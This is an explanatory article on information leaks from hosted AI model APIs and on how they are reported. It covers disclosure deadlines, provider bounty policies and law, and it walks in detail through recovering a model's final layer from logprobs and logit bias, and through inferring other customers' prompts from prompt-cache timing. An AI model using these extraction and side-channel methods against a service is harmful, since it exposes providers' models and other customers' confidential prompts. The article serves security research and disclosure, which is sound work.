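# Reporting security flaws in hosted AI model APIs: notification, fixes and the leakage that remains

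## How hosted model APIs work and how flaws in them are reported

A hosted model API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to an AI model that runs on the provider's own computers. Requests usually come from a program, such as a company's help-desk software, rather than a person typing into a chat window. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their language models this way. Customers receive answers but never a copy of the model, and providers rely on this to protect the model, some of the text that passes through it and other customers' prompts. Researchers have repeatedly worked out parts of a model, hidden reasoning and traces of other customers' prompts from what the API reveals in normal use. They customarily tell the provider before publishing, a practice that comes from ordinary software security.

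### The path of one request

A company might use a hosted model to sort incoming email into complaints and everything else. For each email, the company's program sends the provider a request over an encrypted internet connection. The request contains a key that identifies the customer's account, the name of a model, the prompt (here the sorting instructions and the email) and some settings. One setting caps the length of the answer. Another, the temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Some APIs have also offered a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of words the customer picks. The company could use it to restrict the model to the answers "complaint" and "other".

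Encryption hides the content of these messages but not their size or timing. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can see how long each message is and when it passes. A leak through timing, size or counts, rather than through the content of the answer, is called a side channel.

The provider, or a company that has built a product on the API, often places its own instructions before the user's prompt, and the user does not normally see them. Software then splits the combined text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes as single units. Because many requests begin with the same long instructions, providers keep a prompt cache, which stores the computation for the start of an earlier prompt so the system can reuse it when a new prompt starts the same way. Reuse saves money and makes the answer begin sooner, and a customer can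 detect the difference by timing responses. If several customers share one cache, a quick response to a guessed prompt is evidence that somebody else sent that prompt recently. Researchers have audited live services for this leak.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

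p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A logprob is the natural logarithm of p_i, which equals z_i minus the logarithm of the sum. The logarithm of the sum is the same for every token, so subtracting one logprob from another gives the difference between the two logits. If the API returns −0.22 for "complaint" and −1.72 for "other", the model gives "complaint" a probability of about 80%, and the logit for "complaint" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "other".

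Some APIs return the logprobs of the chosen token and of a few likely alternatives. The email company can use them to identify doubtful cases and send those to a member of staff. The logprobs also contain information about the model's final layer, so a customer who collects enough of them can learn something about how the provider built the model.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of intermediate text, before the visible answer. Providers commonly withhold the trace or show only a summary, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs. But a model that works on a task over several requests needs its earlier reasoning back. A provider can therefore give the customer an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer cannot read but their program returns with the next request. Encrypted text is usually about as long as the text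 inside, so the size of the block shows roughly how much the model wrote. A customer can also attempt a replay, sending a valid block somewhere other than where it came from, and observe how the model responds.

The finished response contains the answer, any logprobs, any encrypted block, and a count of billed tokens. Hidden reasoning is billed too, so the count often reveals how long the reasoning was. If the API sends the answer piece by piece, an observer can also measure the time between pieces.

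### What the leaks expose

Some leaks reveal information about the model itself, such as its dimensions or some of its internal values. These leaks mostly harm the provider, because rivals can infer details it paid to develop. The provider therefore has its own reasons to act, and its customers don't need to do anything.

Leaks of hidden text expose the instructions placed in front of a prompt or the reasoning behind an answer. The hidden text may belong to the provider or to a business that built on the API. The researcher and the provider can disagree about whether a leak is a flaw at all. In its international standard on vulnerability disclosure, 29147, ISO/IEC (2020) defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product or service that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". Returning logprobs on purpose doesn't in itself violate a policy, but if those logprobs let a customer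 reconstruct part of the model, they break a policy that the provider may never have written down. A researcher who reports such a leak may have to argue about what the provider meant to hide as well as what the API does.

A flaw that leaks other customers' data harms people who have no part in the report and may not know it exists. Their exposure also depends on arrangements they cannot see. For example, some customers reach a model through a gateway, an intermediary that forwards many customers' requests under its own account. Even if the provider keeps a separate cache for each account, the gateway's customers may still share one.

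### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a flaw privately and publishing after an agreed time. Besides the ISO/IEC standard, the usual reference is *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an online guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and software vendors since 1988. Many people still use the older name, responsible disclosure. The guide explains that CERT/CC dropped that name because vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while researchers call it irresponsible to leave a flaw open.

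CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six stages. A researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. The vendor confirms and prioritizes the report, then develops and tests a remedy, which the reporter may check. After that, the flaw and the remedy become public, and whoever runs the affected systems applies the remedy.

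An embargo is the period between the report and publication in which the finder keeps the flaw secret so that the vendor can deal with it. CERT/CC asks for a definite end date and a length of a few days to a few months, and rules out repeated extensions that would postpone publication indefinitely. It also distinguishes an embargo from a non-disclosure agreement, which is a binding contract. An embargo applies only to those who accept it, so it does not restrain an attacker who finds the same flaw, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out. Signs of active attack justify early publication, as does a vendor's ignoring the report or denying the flaw. Honest progress by the vendor is a reason to wait.

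### Why ninety days

ISO/IEC treats a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a vendor's policy and does not specify its length. Organisations frustrated by slow fixes set their own deadlines. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues at Google (2010) complained that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. They proposed an upper bound of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. In February 2015 Google settled on 90 days.

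The 90-day limit spread largely through Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products. Google's researchers had let vendors set the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team chose 90 days, which it thought demanding but achievable, and urged other researchers to set deadlines too. By July 2025 its tracker listed 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule, of which 95 had become public without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, for products that it chose to examine, and some vendors met the deadline by putting Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's. Still, Google had tried both approaches, and letting vendors set the date had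 worked worse.

From 2021, if a vendor shipped a patch in time, Google Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users could install it. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77.

Project Zero abandoned that second part in November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and the limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons. Language models help attackers find the same flaw during the embargo and turn a published patch into a working attack faster. They also help the team find several flaws a week in some targets where it used to find a few a year. The limit falls in stages because vendors objected that a sudden change would expose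 unfixed flaws to attackers. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also replaces the 90-day limit for flaws that its models find in other people's software, with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

### What changes when the product is a hosted service

All of these periods developed around software that people install. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, notes that a flaw is fixed for the end user only once the update is on the device. In the terms of CERT/CC's *Deployment*, the provider of a hosted API both writes the fix and deploys it, so it can change the service for every customer at once. The argument for giving users an extra month to install a patch therefore does not apply.

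Designing a change still takes time, and for an API it can take a long time. Evans and colleagues noted that a design error takes longer to repair than a simple coding slip, and many API leaks come from features working as designed. Withdrawing logprobs, for example, closes a leak but also breaks the email company's sorting program. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, universal vulnerabilities often affect multiple models or providers, and coordinated disclosure has few precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning. When one provider's fix becomes public, it can alert attackers to the same flaw at a provider that has not yet fixed it.

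Users of a hosted API install nothing when a flaw is fixed, so they may never hear of the fix. CERT/CC observes that flaws in cloud services become public less often than flaws in products. Even when the repair is complete, a customer whose prompts were exposed for six months cannot judge the damage without knowing about the exposure. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which addresses online services as well as software makers. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* that the agencies object to silent fixes. They want suppliers to publish advisories and give flaws identifiers in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Providers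 can decline to follow this guidance.

Outsiders can check the change only by testing the live service. With installed software, researchers can take a patch apart to see what the vendor altered. Attackers can too, which is why Project Zero now assumes that they learn of a flaw almost as soon as its patch is released. A hosted API has no patch to inspect, so researchers have to send requests again and measure the responses, which the provider's terms may forbid. The five agencies recommend a "safe harbor" clause, in which the provider promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. Even with permission, a researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the provider removed the cause or blocked only the version tested. The provider can also change the service again without telling anyone, so test results need to be dated.

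Help Net Security reports that Project Zero long struggled to judge whether vendors had fixed the bugs it reported, especially in code that vendors do not ship to users or make public. The team and a vendor often went back and forth several times before they agreed. Under the new rule, the publication date no longer depends on that judgment. A researcher who reports a flaw in an API can also set a publication date at the start, so that the findings can appear without agreement on whether the flaw is gone.

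### Fix and mitigation

A fix removes the cause of a flaw, while a mitigation leaves the cause in place but makes the flaw harder or more expensive to exploit. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* makes nearly the same distinction, using definitions from the US Department of Defense, and calls the complete repair "remediation". ISO/IEC uses that word more loosely, for any change that either removes or mitigates a vulnerability. A provider can therefore truthfully report an issue as "remediated" while its cause remains.

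Fixes for a shared prompt cache can differ greatly in how much leakage they leave. Suppose a cached prompt makes the answer start a tenth of a second sooner, and the provider tries to hide the gap by adding random delays. An attacker can average out the delays over many requests. The number needed grows roughly with (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the gap and σ the spread of the delays, so tripling the spread means the attacker needs nine times as many requests but can still detect the gap. If the provider instead gives every customer a separate cache, one customer's prompts no longer affect another's response times, however many requests the attacker sends, but the provider loses the savings from sharing.

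CERT/CC regards mitigation as a stopgap until there is a full fix. With an API, the stopgap can become permanent because the cause of the flaw is often something customers want, such as speed or logprobs. A fix can also be incomplete. CERT/CC warns that a report often describes one route to a flaw when other routes lead to the same code, so the vendor has to search for them before choosing a fix. In the cache example, giving each account a separate cache still leaves the gateway's customers exposed to one another. Residual leakage is whatever an outsider can still obtain after a fix or mitigation.

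## What providers' policies promise to people who report flaws

Where a researcher should report a leak in a hosted API depends on what the provider counts as a flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all accept reports from outsiders and run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Their rules deal mainly with break-ins to websites and servers, and are less suited to leaks through a model's ordinary answers.

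### The rules side by side

OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties for others. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's rules there sets out the embargo and the legal terms. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers from the same month gives a target for its first reply (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI later opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse risks that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

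Anthropic uses a similar platform, HackerOne, and its bounty rules there date from May 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers its internet-facing systems in general. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI flaws. Google's general bounty rules, as of February 2025, contain its disclosure terms.

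Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, covers the Copilot assistants in Windows, the Edge browser and a few other places. The programme does not cover flaws in model APIs that Microsoft hosts for businesses, though these may earn a reward under the company's standard award policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Bugcrowd; Safety Bug Bounty; a web form for model behaviour | HackerOne; an email address for model safety | Google's bug-hunting site; feedback buttons in products for content problems | Microsoft's researcher portal |
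| First reply | Aims for 3 business days | Within 3 business days | "Promptly" | No time in the Copilot rules |
| Embargo | Until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Reasonable advance notice | Separate disclosure terms |
| Reward | $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000 | Paid to the first reproducible report | Up to $20,000 for AI flaws, before bonuses | $100 to $30,000 |
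| Legal protection | Safe harbour for research within the rules | Safe harbour if Anthropic judges the research to be in good faith | No promise in the general rules; testing must not break any law | Separate safe harbour document |
| Publishing an unfixed flaw | No stated right | Right acknowledged, but timing needs Anthropic's confirmation | Allowed, usually at the cost of the reward | Separate disclosure terms |

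OpenAI's 90 days are a target for its security team. If the period ends without authorisation, the rules give the finder no right to publish. The CVE policy is more open-ended. It asks finders to keep quiet until OpenAI has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation", and the company begins to agree a date only after that. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which they may publish without its confirmation. A researcher who wants the definite end date that CERT/CC recommends has to propose it.

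Google leaves more of the decision to publish to the finder. In its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company describes its position as "we buy bugs, not silence" and says its ordinary disclosure terms also apply to generative AI. Someone who publishes without reasonable notice usually forfeits the reward, though Google decides case by case.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise legal protection only for research that follows their rules, including the embargo. A researcher who gives up on a slow fix and publishes could therefore lose the promise not to sue, as well as money. Even announcing a deadline at the start, as Google's Project Zero does, is awkward. Under Anthropic's general policy, reporters are asked to include any plans for publication, but the policy also forbids threats to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner", and Anthropic alone decides who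 acted in good faith.

The policies' testing limits also affect research on API leaks. Researchers may use only their own accounts, but one person can still test a shared prompt cache by opening two accounts and looking for traces of one from the other. Timing tests need many requests, however, and Anthropic rules out tools that generate substantial traffic, while Google discourages tools that automatically generate very large volumes of it. Neither company gives a number, so a careful researcher would ask before testing.

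Smaller companies vary much more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states when the company treats outside research as authorised, but many others publish no policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel at 96 (36%), though only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one. Among the 48 companies whose policies mention AI flaws, 67% offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those whose policies don't mention AI. The sample came from product lists by the market research company Gartner, so obscure providers are probably worse than these figures suggest.

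### Security flaws and unwanted behaviour

Most of these policies separate security vulnerabilities from unwanted model behaviour. If a user persuades a chatbot to write insults, that is unwanted behaviour, because nobody has broken into anything. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant send its user's files to a stranger, that is a security vulnerability, because the victim took no part in the attack. Microsoft rates that kind of attack as critical if the victim doesn't have to click on anything and as important if they do. Its Copilot bounty pays nothing for a prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a model's input, if only the attacker is affected.

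OpenAI's security bounty excludes problems with the content of prompts and answers unless they have a further security effect that OpenAI can verify. The excluded problems include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Anthropic excludes the same problems but accepts reports of them by email, and it separately pays invited researchers for some jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs. Google's AI programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections on their own and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

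Google has given the fullest reasons. Its 2024 post says that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters for a bounty that pays the first finder, and there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model. Google's staff struggle to reproduce reports because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a failure may appear only once in a hundred attempts. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that feedback buttons inside a product record the model version and context, which engineers need for retraining. OpenAI's shorter explanation is that safety problems aren't discrete bugs it can fix directly.

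These are good reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of a bounty, but they apply poorly to leaks from an API. If the returned logprobs reveal part of a model, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the provider can make a specific change, such as withdrawing a setting. A timing leak takes many requests to reproduce, but the result is stable. However, researchers find these leaks by sending prompts and examining responses, which is also how people find jailbreaks, so staff sorting reports quickly could put both in the same category.

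Piao and colleagues found that companies across the industry mostly accept reports of flaws they can describe in terms of a security goal. Every policy that mentioned access to other people's data or unauthorised actions put them in scope. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction accepted it, but only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks and one of seven accepted hallucinations. Google and Microsoft were the first companies in the sample to explicitly accept reports of model extraction, in 2023, although researchers had published the first academic extraction attack in 2016.

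OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent at least half the time, and of ways to bypass controls against automated accounts. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. The company may move a report between its two bounty programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one need not resubmit it.

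### Where weights, reasoning and training data fall

Microsoft's category "inferential information disclosure" describes API leaks almost exactly. It covers using a model, including through its legitimate interface, to infer something about its training data, its design or weights, or other people's inputs. The inference must be sufficiently accurate, but Microsoft does not define how accurate that is. Severity depends on how confidential the information is. Stealing a confidential model is rated critical, and Microsoft's example is building a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses.

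In Microsoft's Copilot programme, a critical flaw of this kind earns up to $8,000, compared with up to $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure, such as a badly configured storage account, and up to $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even though Copilot has used those models. Someone who finds a leak in a product built on another company's model may therefore have to work out which company caused it.

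Google's early criteria for model theft were narrower. Google (2023) accepted attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model and rejected those that recovered them imprecisely. Someone who worked out only the width of a single layer would have had a weak claim, although a rival might find that figure useful. SecurityWeek describes the 2025 programme as covering attacks that "exfiltrate model parameters". The largest reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) puts the maximum reward at $30,000, including bonuses.

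OpenAI handles research on leaked weights and training data separately from its security bounty. Researchers may email their papers to the company, which pays for them "in some very limited cases". OpenAI's safe harbour also covers research on model problems that earn no reward, which may matter more to an academic than the money.

Of the four companies, only OpenAI mentions hidden reasoning. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, as well as vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. A visible answer that repeats the model's reasoning trace fits the first description. A token count that shows only how long the model reasoned fits less clearly, because the provider sends the count on purpose. Microsoft doesn't treat extracting a service's system prompt (the hidden instructions placed before the user's) as a vulnerability,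 and its table has no entry for reasoning.

Anthropic's rules don't mention weights or reasoning. They cover flaws in infrastructure and code but exclude problems with model content, and the company's general policy also excludes adversarial testing of its models. If a researcher replays an encrypted reasoning block and the model discloses its contents, the fault is in the code, which didn't check where the block came from. But the evidence is a model's answer, so the researcher would do well to describe the missing check first.

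Microsoft's table rates reconstructing a confidential training record as an important flaw, and showing only that a record was in the training set as a moderate one. It also rates extracting or reconstructing other users' prompts as important if the text is confidential. An attacker using a shared prompt cache can only confirm guesses about those prompts, and the table has no entry for that, so it is unclear how Microsoft would rate the leak. Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that extract sensitive data, but SecurityWeek does not say whether confirming a guess qualifies.

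### CVE numbers for a service nobody installs

OpenAI is authorised to issue CVE numbers. In its 2025 policy, it says it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users have to act on, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or other safety problems.

Under OpenAI's policy, most of the leaks a hosted API can have would get no identifier, even after OpenAI had confirmed and fixed them. This is a reasonable use of a catalogue meant to show people what to update, because OpenAI has already repaired such flaws on its own servers. But it falls short of what the five government agencies ask for in their guidance against silent fixes.

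OpenAI offers to agree on a publication date with the finder once it has a solution, and to credit them if they wish. The finder's own paper or blog post may still be the only public record of the flaw.

### What the providers ask of others

OpenAI and Anthropic also find flaws in other companies' software, and their rules for those cases favour the vendor less than their rules for incoming reports favour the finder. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit OpenAI to a timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't reply or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or to protect the public interest. OpenAI decides when these conditions hold. It can also share the details with government agencies without the vendor's permission.

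OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls the open-ended timetable in its outbound policy "developer-friendly". The company expects its models to find more and subtler flaws, some of which will take longer to repair. That is a sound reason for patience with volunteers who maintain free software, but it does not explain why an outsider who reports a flaw to OpenAI has no equivalent right to publish when OpenAI is slow. A researcher who followed that policy when reporting a flaw to OpenAI could break the bounty rules.

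The contrast between outgoing and incoming reports is sharper at Anthropic. When it reports a flaw to a vendor, the 30-day and 45-day limits it adopts in January 2027 allow a 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress. If attackers are using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, it contacts an outside coordinator and publishes when the limit expires. Anthropic promises none of these deadlines to people who report flaws to it, only its best efforts to finish the investigation promptly.

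Hosted services should arguably be treated differently. Customers can protect themselves from an unfixed flaw in an API only by no longer using it, so early publication may help attackers more than customers. But the provider doesn't have to wait for users to install an update. A time limit that can be extended while a fix is in progress, like the one Anthropic gives others, would allow for both concerns.

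### Proposals for shared reporting and safe harbour

When several providers share a flaw, the finder has to report it to each one. Anthropic explicitly asks finders to do this and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. OpenAI's bounty rules include a confidentiality clause with no stated exception for such reports, so the finder should ask OpenAI before telling a competitor about the same leak.

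*FLARE-AI* examines this problem and proposes a single form. Its team, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details that developers said they needed, such as the version and whether the person had used the website or the API. Without those details, a provider may be unable to reproduce an API leak.

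The team's system has six required fields and can send one report to many developers and coordinators, in a format that software can sort. It accepts flaws of every kind, following the broad definition in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, so the finder need not decide whether a leak is a security matter before reporting it. The team consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports this way. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs. It found little evidence that developers now pass reports to their competitors. With this system they would not have to, because the finder chooses the recipients.

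*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where organisations subscribe to reports by subject. Meta, for example, could ask for every report about one of its Llama models. The paper also wants legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. For API leaks, such a centre would shorten the time between one provider repairing a flaw and another hearing of it. But its store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. *FLARE-AI* keeps no central copy by default, partly to reduce that risk.

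The case for a common safe harbour is that providers' individual promises differ and leave a lot to each company's judgment. One provider's promise also doesn't bind a public prosecutor, or another provider whose model has the same flaw. Some transparency measures require less than a safe harbour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes a criterion on whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. On that wording, a company could meet the criterion by disclosing a policy unfriendly to evaluators.

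Providers have reasons to be cautious about a wider promise. An attacker caught extracting a model could claim to be doing research, and heavy testing can disturb other customers. The existing rules already address these risks by requiring researchers to report promptly and take no more data than they need to prove the flaw. A common safe harbour could keep those conditions and use a stated test of good faith, instead of leaving that judgment to the company alone.

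### Whether the law requires a fix

The EU AI Act does not give someone who finds an API leak a right to have it fixed. Article 73, which *FLARE-AI* cites as a sign that governments are beginning to require incident reports, concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers of those models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models.

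The Act limits the term "serious incident" to grave outcomes, such as a death or serious damage to property. A private demonstration that an API reveals part of a model's last layer would not normally qualify. The cybersecurity duty is more relevant, because a provider that knowingly left its weights open to extraction would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate. But Article 55 sets no deadline for fixing a reported flaw and doesn't require the provider to publish it.

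Data protection law offers more than providers' policies when a flaw exposes other customers' prompts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. However, a flaw that nobody has exploited may not count as a breach, and a provider that keeps no record that would reveal misuse may be unable to tell whether anyone has exploited it.

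### How companies handle the reports

A company's published policy doesn't show what happens after a report arrives, and a company with a narrow policy can still be responsive. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, which has fixed flaws caused by prompt injection although its policy doesn't mention AI. Their method also couldn't detect private bounties or fixes that companies made after internal testing. By contrast, they mention an earlier team that received little response after reporting a flaw in several commercial language models.

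In its first year of offering rewards for generative AI flaws, Google received more than 140 reports. About one in six led the product team to make a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its other bounty programmes. Google did not break the figure down by type of flaw, give the time each change took or say whether the mitigations removed the cause. Reply times are also weak evidence of how well a company fixes flaws, since it can acknowledge every report within three days and take a year over the repair.

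## Experiments: recovering part of a model from its output probabilities

One of the few API leaks with a public record from the first notice to the provider's change involves the scores a model uses to choose words. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary requests to OpenAI's API could reveal the exact width of a model's final layer and, for two older models, nearly all of the layer's weights. They told the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI let them test the attack on its models and checked the results, then changed its API, which made the attack more expensive but did not remove its cause.

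### Why full scores reveal a model's width

A language model ends with a simple step. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The final layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns:

z = W · g

Here g is the hidden state, z is the list of logits, and h is the model's width. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Only the h numbers in g determine the list of logits, however long it is.

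In a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Logit for (1, 2) | Logit for (3, 1) | Logit for (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For token D and the second prompt, the calculation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The third column of logits is the sum of the first two, so it is not independent of them. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at 2. Someone could learn the width by counting the independent columns of logits, without seeing W or the hidden states.

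For a real model, an attacker likewise collects the logits for more and more prompts until the rank stops growing. The rank can never exceed h, and it reaches h as long as the hidden states vary in every direction, which they almost always do. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the rank rose with each prompt up to 2,048 and then stopped.

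Computers round their results, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. The team therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much the data vary along each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. The estimated width was exact or off by one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757, but the documented width is 768. At its normal precision, that model uses only 757 directions, so the method had measured the width in use.

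An attacker who wants only the width needs the scores of slightly more than h tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, so finding the width costs much less than recovering the layer.

### Recovering the layer itself

The attacker can also recover most of W from the same logits. In the toy model, the first two columns of logits form a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is W multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker knows the product but not the 2-by-2 matrix, so they know W only up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix, usually written G.

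Sending more prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty. A different model whose final layer had those four rows, and whose hidden states were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), would produce the same logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that for the usual transformer designs no attacker can recover W exactly from the outputs alone. But the relations between tokens are the same in both versions. The row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is twice the row for A minus the row for B.

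For a large model, the attack leaves a small part of the layer unknown. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million, so an attacker lacks roughly 4% of the information in the layer. After the team fitted the best G for each of the six open models, the recovered layer differed from the true one by a typical error of 0.00003 to 0.0006 per entry, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix.

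The team could also narrow the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection, because most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last step. That cuts the number of unknowns by about half, but the calculation grows so quickly with the model's width that they managed it only on a tiny model. If providers store weights in a coarse number format, only one choice of G would give a W whose entries all fit that format, but finding that G is a hard problem in general.

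The method works only on the last layer. The steps before it are nonlinear, so their outputs don't combine in this way, and the team saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

### From five logprobs to the full list

No provider that the team knew of returned all the logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. Together, these two features were enough to recover the full list of logits.

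Let R be the likeliest token for some prompt and i a token far down the list. The customer adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. The API then returns these two logprobs:

y_i = z_i + B − L

y_R = z_R − L

L is the logarithm of the sum over the whole vocabulary, as changed by the bias. It is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the customer subtracts one from the other:

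z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose B is 20 and the API returns −0.01 for token i and −5.01 for R. R's logit is then higher than token i's by −5.01 + 0.01 + 20 = 15. Without the bias, token i would have been about three million times less likely than R and would not have appeared in the top five. Carlini and colleagues print the last equation with the sign of B reversed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives an equivalent formula with the sign used here.

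One request can bias four tokens and use R as the fifth, so each request recovers four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. The customer learns only the difference between each logit and one fixed token's logit, but this doesn't affect the rank. In the toy model, subtracting A's logit from each column gives (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, −1, 3, 1), and the third is still the sum of the first two.

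The team also made the model repeat the same token many times, so that one request returned logprobs at several positions. An even easier method had worked earlier, when OpenAI returned logprobs for the prompt's tokens if the customer asked the API to echo the prompt. In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining the echo and logprobs options.

Narrowing the settings would have given only limited protection. The team considered an API that returned only the top logprob and allowed no bias except −1. If a customer lowers another token's score by 1, the top token becomes very slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals how likely the lowered token was.

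An attacker can recover information about logits without logprobs. If the API always returns the most likely token, the attacker can raise another token's score until that token is returned instead. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits. Morris and colleagues had already described ways of recovering probabilities through logit bias in *Language Model Inversion* (2023), a paper on reconstructing hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities. Carlini's team made this much faster by testing many tokens in one request, since each answer shows that one token scored higher than all the others.

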